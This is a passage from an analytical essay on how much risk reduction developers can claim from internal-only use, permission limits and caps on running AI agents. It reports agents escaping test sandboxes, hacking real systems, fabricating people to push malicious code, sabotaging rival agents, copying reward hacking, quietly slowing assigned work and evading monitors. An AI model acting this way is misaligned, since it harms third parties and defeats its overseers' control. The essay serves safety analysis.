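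Brinton's rule would address the misalignment risks in the table that internal-only use leaves unchanged. The agents with access to training code and safety research would be somewhat less capable, and outsiders would have had a chance to find their faults. But a company that wanted to use its best model for research would have to release it first, which would open the two outside pathways and add a risk of misuse. The rule would also need an exception for testing, since nobody can judge whether a model is fit for release without running it. That exception could grow to cover most internal use.

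The disagreement depends largely on how much of the harm would come from internal use. Six of the eight pathways are internal, but that doesn't settle the question, because one pathway could outweigh the other seven. Anthropic's judgment that external use is less dangerous is better evidence, though Anthropic is the company being assessed. If that judgment is right, an internal-only rule deserves a credit not much above 1 for misalignment, and a developer needs other grounds for calling a heavily used internal model safe.

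### What the law requires for internal use

Most duties in AI law begin when a company offers a model to others, so a developer that uses a model only internally may avoid some of them. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper examine this problem in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

California's SB 53 addresses internal use. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

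But SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new model only once they deploy it, and it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. The requirement therefore does not apply to a model that, like Model 2, never leaves the company. The summaries for the state are not public either. An outside reviewer who wants to check a credit for internal-only use may have nothing to read except what the developer chooses to share.

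New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it similar to California's law. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble adds that purely internal use does not count as placing a model on the market if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. It is unclear how this applies to an agent that writes much of the code behind a company's products. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, go further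 by committing to assess severe risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life.

Kwon and Casper identify this kind of unclear scope as one gap. They also point out that an assessment can miss later changes, because companies keep altering the systems they use internally. A pathway table has the same weakness, since it goes out of date as soon as staff give the model a new kind of work. Regulators also depend on developers for information about internal use. A model used only internally has no customers who could notice and report its misconduct, so the only witnesses are the developer's own staff.

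## Crediting limits on tools and permissions

A model that stays inside the company can still do harm there, so developers also limit its tools and what it may do with them. Such a limit can remove high-stakes opportunities while barely changing how much work the model does. In the illustrative case, the 1,000 high-stakes tasks involve the code that trains the developer's next model. Suppose the developer lets the agent read the code but not change it in 950 of those tasks. The agent still carries out 100,000 tasks, so counting tasks gives a credit of 1. But the high-stakes opportunities fall from 1,000 to 50, which gives a credit of 20.

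The limit has to remove the opportunity in practice, though. Read-only access reduces risk very little if engineers paste in the agent's suggested changes without reading them, because the agent can still plant a flaw.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describe a system's opportunities for harm in three parts. The deployment context is the system's intended use and the environment it runs in. Affordances are the system's resources and opportunities for affecting the world. Permissions are its authorizations to use those affordances.

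Suppose an airline uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent's deployment context is customer service at a company with a live payment system. Its connection to that system is an affordance, and its authority to pay out up to $200 without approval is a permission. The airline could reduce its exposure by moving the agent to a different job, cutting the connection or lowering the $200 limit.

Stix and colleagues suggest that developers assess whether the deployment context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. For each affordance, they suggest asking whether the task needs it and considering every action it would make possible, including harmful ones. For permissions, they suggest following the security principle of least privilege, granting only the minimum that the task requires. They also warn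 that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more affordances or permissions.

Stix and colleagues focus on these outside factors because researchers still understand little about which capabilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. But they give no numbers, so the analyst has to supply them.

Bengio and colleagues use three similar factors, which they call criticality, access and permissions. Criticality corresponds to the stakes of the deployment context, and access is close to what Stix and colleagues call affordances. A high-stakes opportunity generally needs all three: a setting where harm would be severe, a channel for causing it and the practical ability to use that channel, so taking away any one of them usually removes the opportunity.

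Removing a tool reduces risk only if the model has no substitute for it. An agent that loses its email account but keeps a chat tool can still send data to outsiders. If either channel is enough for a harmful act, removing one deserves little or no credit against a model that is looking for a chance to carry out that act. The analyst should therefore count the model's remaining opportunities for harm rather than the tools removed.

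### Eight hazards

A limit can also fail because of how a company works. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied safety methods from other industries to a typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They used one of these methods, systems-theoretic process analysis, to identify eight hazards, which are dangerous states that can arise even when no single component has broken. The table lists the hazards and adds how each could affect the credit for a limit.

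| Hazard | Possible effect on the credit |
|---|---|
| The agent has permissions that its task does not require | More exposure remains than the analyst assumed |
| Staff put the agent's output to use without effective independent checks | The agent can cause harm through people who accept its work |
| Only automated filters decide which monitoring data humans see | Staff may not learn that a limit has failed |
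| Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | The limit is more likely to fail than it was with an earlier model |
| The agent works on problems beyond its validated range | The evidence behind the estimate may not apply |
| The agent works faster than staff can detect problems and step in | A failed limit does more damage before anyone restores it |
| The agent influences its own safety tests, monitoring tools or training data | Measurements of how often limits fail may be wrong |
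| Other systems depend on the agent, so staff can't safely shut it down or undo its work | A failed limit takes longer to restore |

Carlucci and colleagues derive three requirements for handling excess permissions. The company must keep permissions to the minimum for the current task and adjust them as the task proceeds. If the agent has too many, the company must notice and revoke them before the agent uses them. If the agent has already used them and caused a loss, the company must undo the changes, including any accounts the agent created. A written policy is not enough to meet these requirements. In one of their scenarios, staff withdraw a permission, but the agent keeps it through a login credential issued before the change.

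Carlucci and colleagues don't rank the hazards or estimate how likely they are. They argue that, without operating data from inside a developer, such figures would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". That is a reasonable warning about any number an outsider assigns to a leak, but an analyst who credits a limit without mentioning leaks is in effect setting that number to zero.

### The leak formula

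Suppose a limit is meant to leave a fraction r of the original exposure, and L is its leak probability, the chance that it doesn't hold. If a failed limit restores all of the exposure, then on average

residual exposure = (1 − L) × r + L

and the credit is 1 divided by this figure. A limit meant to remove 99% of exposure has an r of 1% and would earn a credit of 100 if it were certain to hold. With a leak probability of 5%, the residual exposure is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.0595, and the credit is only about 17.

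| Exposure the limit should remove | L = 0 | L = 1% | L = 5% | L = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |

The credit can never exceed 1/L, where L is the leak probability. If L is 5%, the credit is at most 20, even for a limit designed to remove all exposure. A developer whose limit is already designed to remove 99% of exposure therefore gains little by making it stricter and much more by making it reliable.

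For type C, the model that waits for a good opportunity, the analyst should apply the leak to the risk instead of the exposure. The restricted year contains two good opportunities on average, which gives a risk of 0.43%. Suppose the developer limits the agent's tools so as to remove 95% of good opportunities, leaving 0.1. If the limit holds, the risk is 0.5% × (1 − e^(−0.1)), or 0.048%. If it fails for the whole year, the risk returns to 0.43%. With a leak probability of 5%,

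risk = 0.95 × 0.048% + 0.05 × 0.43% ≈ 0.07%

This is a credit of about 6.5, and the agent still does all 100,000 tasks. To get the same reduction by cutting tasks at random, the developer would have to drop to about 7,200 tasks a year.

The result changes if the limit fails briefly and often. If it failed on a random 5% of tasks throughout the year, the average exposure would be the same, but the risk would be 0.09%. The limit would let through at least one good opportunity in about 10% of years, compared with only about 4% if it failed for one whole year in 20, because the opportunities it let through would then fall in the same few years.

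The same limit deserves almost no credit against type B, a shared fault that would fire about 100 times in the restricted year without the limit. Removing 95% of the occasions still leaves about five firings, so at least one is nearly certain. A limit that removed every occasion but had the same 5% probability of leaking would deserve the full credit of 20. This is a strong reason to remove a tool completely rather than reduce its use.

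### Test limits that failed in 2026

The best evidence about leaks comes from security tests in which developers assumed that a model couldn't affect the outside world.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the accidental internet connection in its tests to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that built the tests. Neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 runs, found three intrusions across six runs. The worst exposed a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later found a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

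Irregular's error also affected OpenAI, which disclosed that its models had reached the public internet from a misconfigured Irregular test and that one had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic describes a similar coincidence of names in one of its own cases. An analyst who treated the two companies' reports as independent evidence would probably be counting the same weakness twice.

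OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had blocked internet access and communication between agents in many of its training and test environments. The agents got around both limits by exploiting flaws in shared company systems. In July they broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of this.

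Staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to May 26, and an internal team noticed some of the activity that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system by July 8, but agents regained internet access the same day. OpenAI began shutting the tests down on July 19. Repairing a leak therefore doesn't return L to zero, especially if the staff repairing it don't understand how serious the failure was.

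The AISI test of July 2026 was different because nobody had tried to block internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave agents access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' anti-hacking filters to measure the models' full abilities. AISI assumed the agents would attack only the simulated network. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

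AISI's sandbox kept the agents out of the institute's other systems, but the agents had internet access, limited only by a permission that no technical barrier enforced. An analyst could have claimed no credit for isolation here, but might have claimed some for the limit on the exercise's scope. The results suggest that this credit would have been small. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope in nine of its 43 runs, and the other models did so in one of 79. If the scope limit's leak probability for Mythos 5 is 9/43, or 21%, the credit can't exceed 4.8.

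Clearer instructions might have improved this figure. OpenAI notes that AISI's prompt named the networks that were in scope but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. When Anthropic replayed parts of one of its own incidents with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. Mythos 5 is more worrying. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that it frequently attacked in simulated versions of the AISI test, even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. For the same reason, a permission that depends on the model's obedience should earn much less credit than one that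 software enforces.

### Estimating the leak probability

Dividing the six runs by the 141,006 that Anthropic searched gives an estimate for L of one in 23,500, which could be far too low or far too high. If L were that small, a limit meant to remove 99% of exposure would earn almost its full credit of 100.

The figure could be too low because it counts intrusions, not leaks. A run in which the connection was open but the model never used it is not among the six, although the limit failed there too. Such cases may be common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a review of recent internal tests in which the company found various misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside.

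Searches can also miss intrusions. The fourth case lay outside the 141,006 runs, so the analyst can't add it to the six. Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. In a separate check, Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

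The unit used to measure L matters even more. All the known intrusions came from tests built by one firm, and four of the six runs were repeats of a single test. Once an environment is open, every run in it is exposed until someone notices, so L should be the share of environments that are open, not the share of runs with an intrusion. Suppose a developer relies on 20 separately configured environments and finds that one was open. L is then 5% and the credit is 17, even if the developer has run a million tests without an intrusion in the other 19.

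Runs can also affect one another. In the AISI test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent deliberately left account credentials in a public place for other agents to use. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential left by another company's agent. Ten runs out of 122 therefore can't be counted as ten independent observations.

These cases may overstate the danger in ordinary use. Anthropic says that hacking tests encourage persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers repeat them many thousands of times. An agent that drafts contracts has much less reason to look for a way out of its environment. The tests also ran without the filters that protect released models, and Anthropic says its hacking filters would have blocked the three main incidents. Companies publish reports when something has gone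 wrong, so an analyst who reads only those reports won't learn about the environments that agents didn't escape.

Outsiders can't yet tell how these errors balance. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. He also said its claim about the filters was impossible to evaluate without the logs. A reviewer needs both the details of the runs and the logs to choose a suitable denominator. Until developers provide them, it is more honest to give a range for L than a single value. A range from 1% to 20% would put the credit for a 99% limit at anything from 50 down to 4.8.

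Even that range may be generous if the developer has relaxed other safeguards because it trusts the limit. Anthropic considers it safe to test models without their usual filters only if the environment contains them. When the containment fails, the model is then more dangerous than it would have been in ordinary use. If the expected harm during a leak is k times what it would have been with no limit at all, the formula becomes

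residual risk = (1 − L) × r + kL

With r at 1%, L at 5% and k at 3, the credit falls from 17 to 6.3. If k is 20 or more, the limit gets no credit, because its occasional failures do at least as much harm as it prevents.

### Why leaks grow with capability

A limit can fail because someone leaves a path open or because the model breaks through a closed one. Let a be the chance that a path is open, u the chance that the model finds and uses an open path, and b the chance that it breaks through if every path is closed. Then the effective leak probability is

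L = a × u + (1 − a) × b

The chance of a human mistake, a, need not depend on the model, but the other two chances tend to rise as models become more capable. Suppose a is 5%. If a weak model finds an open path 20% of the time and never breaks through a closed one, L is 1%, and a 99% limit gets a credit of 50. If a stronger model finds an open path 90% of the time and breaks through a closed one 5% of the time, L is about 9%, and the same limit with the same settings gets a credit of about 10.

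The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests used open paths and basic techniques, but one scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found a way into a real company. OpenAI's models broke through limits the company had believed were secure. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

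A model's capability matters, but so does its tendency to use what it finds. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training may therefore offset some of the increase in ability. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took the action only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated.

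Carlucci and colleagues observe that an upgrade changes an agent's behavior immediately, while the company's monitoring is still tuned to the old model. They would require the company either to strengthen its safeguards or to restrict what the new model can do until the safeguards are adequate for it. An analyst should likewise re-estimate L for each new model, even if the limit hasn't changed. Permissions that staff choose to widen are a separate problem, because the limit was loosened deliberately rather than having failed.

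### Checking the configuration

An open path is a hidden failure, like a valve stuck shut, so the earlier formula for hidden failures applies. If mistakes arise at a rate of λ a year and staff check the settings every τ years, the chance that a path is open at a random moment is about λτ/2. With one mistake every ten years on average and a check once a year, the chance is 5%. Monthly checks would lower it to about 0.4%. If the model would always find an open path and never break through a closed one, switching from yearly to monthly checks would raise the credit for a 99% limit from 17 to 71.

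Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the environment's configuration before every evaluation. By default, the environment should allow no outside connection except to the model. The company admits that it had largely relied on the configuration alone for defense, and it has added explicit boundaries to the prompt, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also wants testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. In OpenAI's tests, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

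If two layers each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together only 0.25% of the time, and the credit for a 99% limit is 80. If both layers depend on the same mistaken belief, they fail together and the credit falls back to 17. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular was such a belief. A second person reading the same settings document would probably have repeated the error, but someone who tried to reach the internet from inside the environment would have found it.

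Anthropic also recommends having the model under test search the sandbox for weaknesses, try to escape under close supervision, and report any success. This can reveal flaws that people would miss, and it is one of the few checks that lower b as well as a. But a type C model would have a reason not to report a good escape route. A report of no successful escape is therefore weak evidence against timed failures, so the developer should also have a different model or a human team attempt the escape.

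## Crediting a cap on the number of running instances

A cap on instances limits how many instances of a model can run at the same moment, whereas limits on tools affect what each instance can do. The cap need not reduce the total amount of work.

Suppose the developer in the illustrative case has been running up to 1,000 instances at busy times and now caps the number at 100. A hundred instances working around the clock provide 876,000 instance-hours a year, enough to finish all of the agent's 100,000 tasks if the average task takes less than about nine hours. Tasks that arrive at a busy time wait in a queue, so the agent meets the same occasions for harm a little later. The yearly risk stays at 0.10% for type A (independent failures), 1.0% for type B (the shared fault) and 0.43% for type C (the model that waits for a good opportunity).

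If the queue gets so long that staff abandon some tasks, total use falls. The analyst should then base the credit on the number of abandoned tasks, which the developer can count, rather than on the cap.

### How risk grows with the number running

A cap deserves separate credit only if the harm depends on how many instances run at the same time. The table shows the credit for cutting the number of instances from 1,000 to 100 in four cases. The third column compares the two groups at a single moment, and the last compares them over the same total work, which takes the smaller group ten times as long.

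| How risk grows with the number running | Example | Credit at one moment | Credit over the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | Any instance may independently make a serious mistake | 10 | 1 |
| Not at all | Every copy has the same fault, and one copy is enough to do the harm | 1 | 1 |
| Faster than in proportion | Any two instances may clash | 101 | 10 |
| Past a threshold | Harm needs three misaligned instances at once | 530 | 53 |

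When risk is proportional to the number of running instances, a cap that cuts that number tenfold can still justify a credit of 10 over the same amount of work if the harm comes in a burst that staff have to stop. For example, a faulty update might make every running instance lose $200 an hour in wrong payments. If staff take three hours to shut the agent down, 1,000 instances lose $600,000 and 100 instances lose $60,000. But this assumes that staff react equally fast in both cases. If they notice the problem only after $50,000 has been lost, they take ten times as long to notice it with 100 instances, and much of the benefit disappears.

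Clashes between instances can grow faster than the number of instances because the number of pairs does. A hundred instances form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Anthropic published an experiment on such clashes in August 2026. According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, three agents running on the same Claude model each had to port one program to a different programming language. Only one version could end up in use, and nobody had told the agents about each other. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that the agents concluded their rivals were interfering on purpose and began to fight within four hours of noticing one another. They revoked one another's access rights and wrote disguised scripts that repeatedly killed one another's programs.

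新智元 reports that Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and that 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The agents typically removed their hostile scripts, apologized and asked a human to step in. These clashes are therefore a weak example of a route to catastrophe, but they show a kind of harm that one instance working alone can't cause. To prevent it, a cap has to limit how many instances share a system. A rule of one agent per server would prevent the clash, but a company-wide cap of 100 would still allow three agents on one server.

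Groups can also achieve more than the same agents would separately. In another part of the study, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266, compared with 21 for agents working independently, according to *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026). The two groups used different amounts of computing and searched different ranges of code, so the difference in counts does not measure the benefit of cooperation. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, which suggests that the cooperating agents did not merely repeat one search 45 times. Redwood Research found that agents coordinating in the attack on Hugging Face reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

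### When harm needs several instances

Some harmful acts might need several misaligned instances at once. One might write a flawed change to a program, for example, while a second approves it and a third suppresses the alert. Let n be the number of running instances, p the chance that each is misaligned and k the number needed. If the instances are independent, the chance of having enough is

P = 1 − [chance of 0 + chance of 1 + … + chance of k − 1]

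where the chance of exactly j misaligned instances is C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j instances from n.

When k = 3 and p = 1 in 1,000, the chance of none among 1,000 instances is 36.8%, of one 36.8% and of two 18.4%, which leaves 8.0% for three or more. With 100 instances, the chances of none, one and two add up to about 99.985%, which leaves 0.015% for three or more. The credit for capping the number at 100 instead of 1,000 is the ratio of 8.0% to 0.015%, or about 530.

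The credit is so large because cutting the number of instances by a factor of 10 cuts the number of possible trios by a factor of about 1,000. If misaligned instances are rare, the credit for a tenfold cut is about 10^k. Here the credit is less than 1,000 because one misaligned instance is already expected among 1,000 instances.

The figure of 530 applies to a single moment. If the developer runs the other 900 instances' work afterward, in nine more batches of 100, each batch has a 0.015% chance of containing three misaligned instances. The total chance across all ten batches is 0.15%, and the credit falls to 53.

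The cap earns no credit if the instances share a fault. If each instance still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misaligned, but the cause is a single flaw in the weights, so that either all copies are misaligned or none are, then the chance of at least three misaligned instances is 0.1% whether 1,000 or 100 are running.

An estimate that includes both sources of misalignment is much closer to this second case. Suppose each instance has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being misaligned, and there is also a 1% chance, as for type B, that training made every copy misaligned. The total risk is 8.9% with 1,000 instances and 1.0% with 100, for a credit of 8.8. A developer that claims a credit in the hundreds therefore has to show that a fault in all copies is far less likely than 1%.

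When all instances share a fault, a cap helps only if it is below the number of instances the harm requires. If three copies must act together, a cap of two would prevent the harm, provided that one copy can't leave its part of the work for a later one to finish. A cap of 100 would prevent an attack that needs 150 copies, such as sending human reviewers more requests than they can read. The analyst has to be confident about the number needed, though, because the cap would deserve no credit if 90 copies were enough.

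### Misalignment that spreads

Misalignment may also start in one instance and reach others through what it writes. The simplest model of this is a branching process, which epidemiologists use for the early stages of a disease. Its main quantity is the reproduction number R, the average number of further instances that each misaligned instance makes misaligned:

R = c × b

Here c is the number of other instances that read its output, and b is the chance that reading it makes an instance misaligned.

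One case leads to R further cases on average, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first case, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This is 2 cases if R is 0.5 and 10 cases if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the spread continues until it runs out of instances to reach. It can still die out early by luck. If contacts are random and the number of instances is large, the share z that a successful outbreak reaches satisfies

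z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

With R at 2, z is about 80%, and the chance that one case starts a large outbreak is also about 80%.

The effect of a cap depends on which records each instance reads. Suppose every instance reads one shared record, and each harmful entry has a 0.2% chance of affecting a given reader. With 1,000 instances, R, the average number of instances that one affected instance goes on to affect directly, is about 2, and a single case leads to an average of about 640 cases, counting the first. With 100 instances, R is about 0.2 and the average is about 1.25 cases. The cap therefore lowers the expected number of cases by a factor of about 500.

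Now suppose each instance's work goes to six colleagues, and each colleague has a one-in-three chance of being affected. R is then 2, regardless of how many instances run. A cap of 100 limits an outbreak to 100 instances, but an outbreak is almost as likely as without the cap and would still reach about 80% of those instances. If three misaligned instances are enough to cause harm, the cap should get almost no credit.

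A queue can undo the benefit even with a shared record. If entries stay in the record after their writers have finished, later instances read them too. The value of c is then the number of readers over the life of the record, which the cap does not change.

### Cheating in teams and networks

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on such spread. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. The study comprised 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In experiments with several rounds, Vaid counted each agent once per round.

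Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to write code that singled out test inputs, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

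Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labeled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. When the file contained a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

The number of agents by itself had little effect on cheating. When the file was empty, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of the 159 agents in teams of 256 did. This is evidence against crediting a cap merely because it reduces the number of agents.

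Another experiment allows a rough estimate of R. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. With gpt-4.1 the share went from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra showed a smaller increase, from 17% to 58%. If we use these increases of 52, 77 and 41 percentage points as b, each cheat leads to between 6 and 12 more in a team of 16, where it has 15 readers, and to between 1.2 and 2.3 more in a team of four. Cutting the team from 16 to 4 therefore divides R by five but leaves it above 1 for all three models, and the team would have to shrink to two for R to fall below 1 for all of them.

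Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is too few cases to establish that R is zero, because a model with a true cheating rate of 3.5% would still go 84 cases without a cheat about one time in 20. With 1,000 instances reading one record, that rate would give an R of 35. Caps on the number of readers are therefore most useful for models that rarely copy misconduct, because a realistic cap can then bring R below 1.

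Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to track how cheating spread between agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw six neighbors' unlabeled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

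Not all of this was copying. Eleven percent of the 191 agents who were free to choose is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbors. Many of the extra cases were probably responses to seeing honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. An analyst who attributed all the growth to contagion would overestimate R.

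Each agent saw six neighbors, so an agent in a network of 50 would have had as many contacts as one in the network of 256. Rearranging the contacts may matter more than reducing the number of agents. Cheating reached 26% in networks where an agent's neighbors were also each other's neighbors and 34% in networks with random links, but the experiment was too small to show that the difference was real.

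Warnings made readers less likely to copy a cheat. In a team where one of six teammates had cheated and nothing was labeled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one honest agent named the fault and the rule in the team chat, and 2 did after two such warnings. At 2.5%, the rate after two warnings, a team of 16 would have an R of only about 0.4. But when a warning came after the record had labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated. Rejecting cheats gave partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

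Cheating also carried over to new tasks, at least within one conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, where nothing was labeled as accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. How far cheating carries over may therefore depend on what an agent has seen and can still read.

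Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test. Passing a faulty test is also much less serious than sabotage, and a model that readily does it might refuse to commit sabotage. The study gives a reason to measure b for serious misconduct, but it doesn't provide a value.

A less controlled case suggests that the speed is realistic. Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures. According to the technology site tbreak, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions then spread through a shared library to the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Some agents checked the fakes, warned others and filed complaints. According to skybrian's forum post on *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, nobody was monitoring the complaint box.

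### An objection in a shared notebook

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a safety research project in which the company asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and sent their data to an automatic scoring system, and researchers mostly followed the scores and summaries.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the document, describes how one agent then became concerned that it was helping to get data past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and it wrote this decision in the notebook. Later agents read the entry and did the same. The scores continued to look normal, but after three days someone noticed that progress was slow, opened the notebook and found that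 the objection had spread to several agents.

It is debatable whether this was misalignment. Mowshowitz thinks it was probably a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, since the agents had a plausible reason to be uneasy about inventing ways to corrupt models. He agrees that quietly doing less is a bad way to refuse. In assessing a cap on instances, the agents' motive matters less than how the first agent influenced the later ones. The later agents did not need to run at the same time as the first, because the notebook was still there when they started. A cap would have slowed the work, but every later agent could still have read the same entry.

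### Spread in risk reports

If misalignment can spread this way, testing the model before deployment may miss most of the danger. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such spread is the most likely near-term route to models that consistently work against their developers. Context-dependent misalignment might first appear during use, for example on an unusually ambitious real-world task. An instance with a long-term goal would then have a reason to pass the goal on to other instances, since they could also work toward it.

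This route may require less ability than deceiving the developer from the start, because the model doesn't have to hide anything during training or testing. As an example of a trait that spread during use, Redwood Research cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. More capable models might pass on a goal through shared code, or start an unauthorized copy that changes the memory files or standing instructions of other instances. In these cases a single instance could reach thousands of others, so c would depend on its access to the company's systems, not on how many other instances read its work. Redwood Research considers this quite unlikely for current models, which are not reliable or stealthy enough.

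It found no discussion of such spread in the safety documents for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark. The exception was Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, which offers an answer to the concern. That report was published before Redwood Research's post.

Anthropic argues that instances of its models have few ways to reach one another unseen. They can edit code, send internal messages or ask users to post something, but these all involve text that automated monitors check or employees are likely to read. If a large piece of harmful information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, someone would probably come across it. The first attempt might also fail to spread but still be detected. Anthropic accepts that models could use text that people can't interpret or find an unmonitored channel, but it considers this risk low. Anthropic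 limits the argument to attacks that take days or do damage it can undo.

Redwood Research largely agrees with this assessment for Mythos Preview, but objects that Anthropic never refers back to the analysis in its overall conclusions. It expects the argument to fail once models get better at planning and hiding, and it doubts that failed early attempts would give much warning, because a misaligned instance with no good opportunity to spread its goal might not try.

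The notebook case partly supports Anthropic. The objection was in plain text, and a person found it within a few days. But that person looked because the work was slow, and no monitor had raised an alarm. A harmful message that didn't slow the work might have gone unnoticed for longer. The 27 minutes in Google DeepMind's experiment would also leave people little time to read anything.

Anthropic's argument depends on how many instances the message has to reach. Suppose each instance that receives it gives people or monitors an independent 1% chance of noticing. The chance that it is noticed is then 95% if it reaches 300 instances, 63% if it reaches 100, and 3% if it reaches three. The argument is therefore strong against a plan that needs hundreds of instances but weak against one that needs only a few. As with repeated attacks, the chances may not be independent. According to Mowshowitz,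 one of Anthropic's two main monitors reads only what a model writes, and the other, which also reads what the model receives, covers a quarter of the potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools.

Redwood Research proposes that Anthropic add spread between instances to its list of risk pathways and assess whether a model's motivations remain stable throughout its deployment. A developer that claims credit for a cap would do this by recording which instances read each other's work and how often they copy misconduct from it. If each instance's work has as many readers after the cap as before, the cap has not lowered R.

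## Crediting short tasks and limited memory

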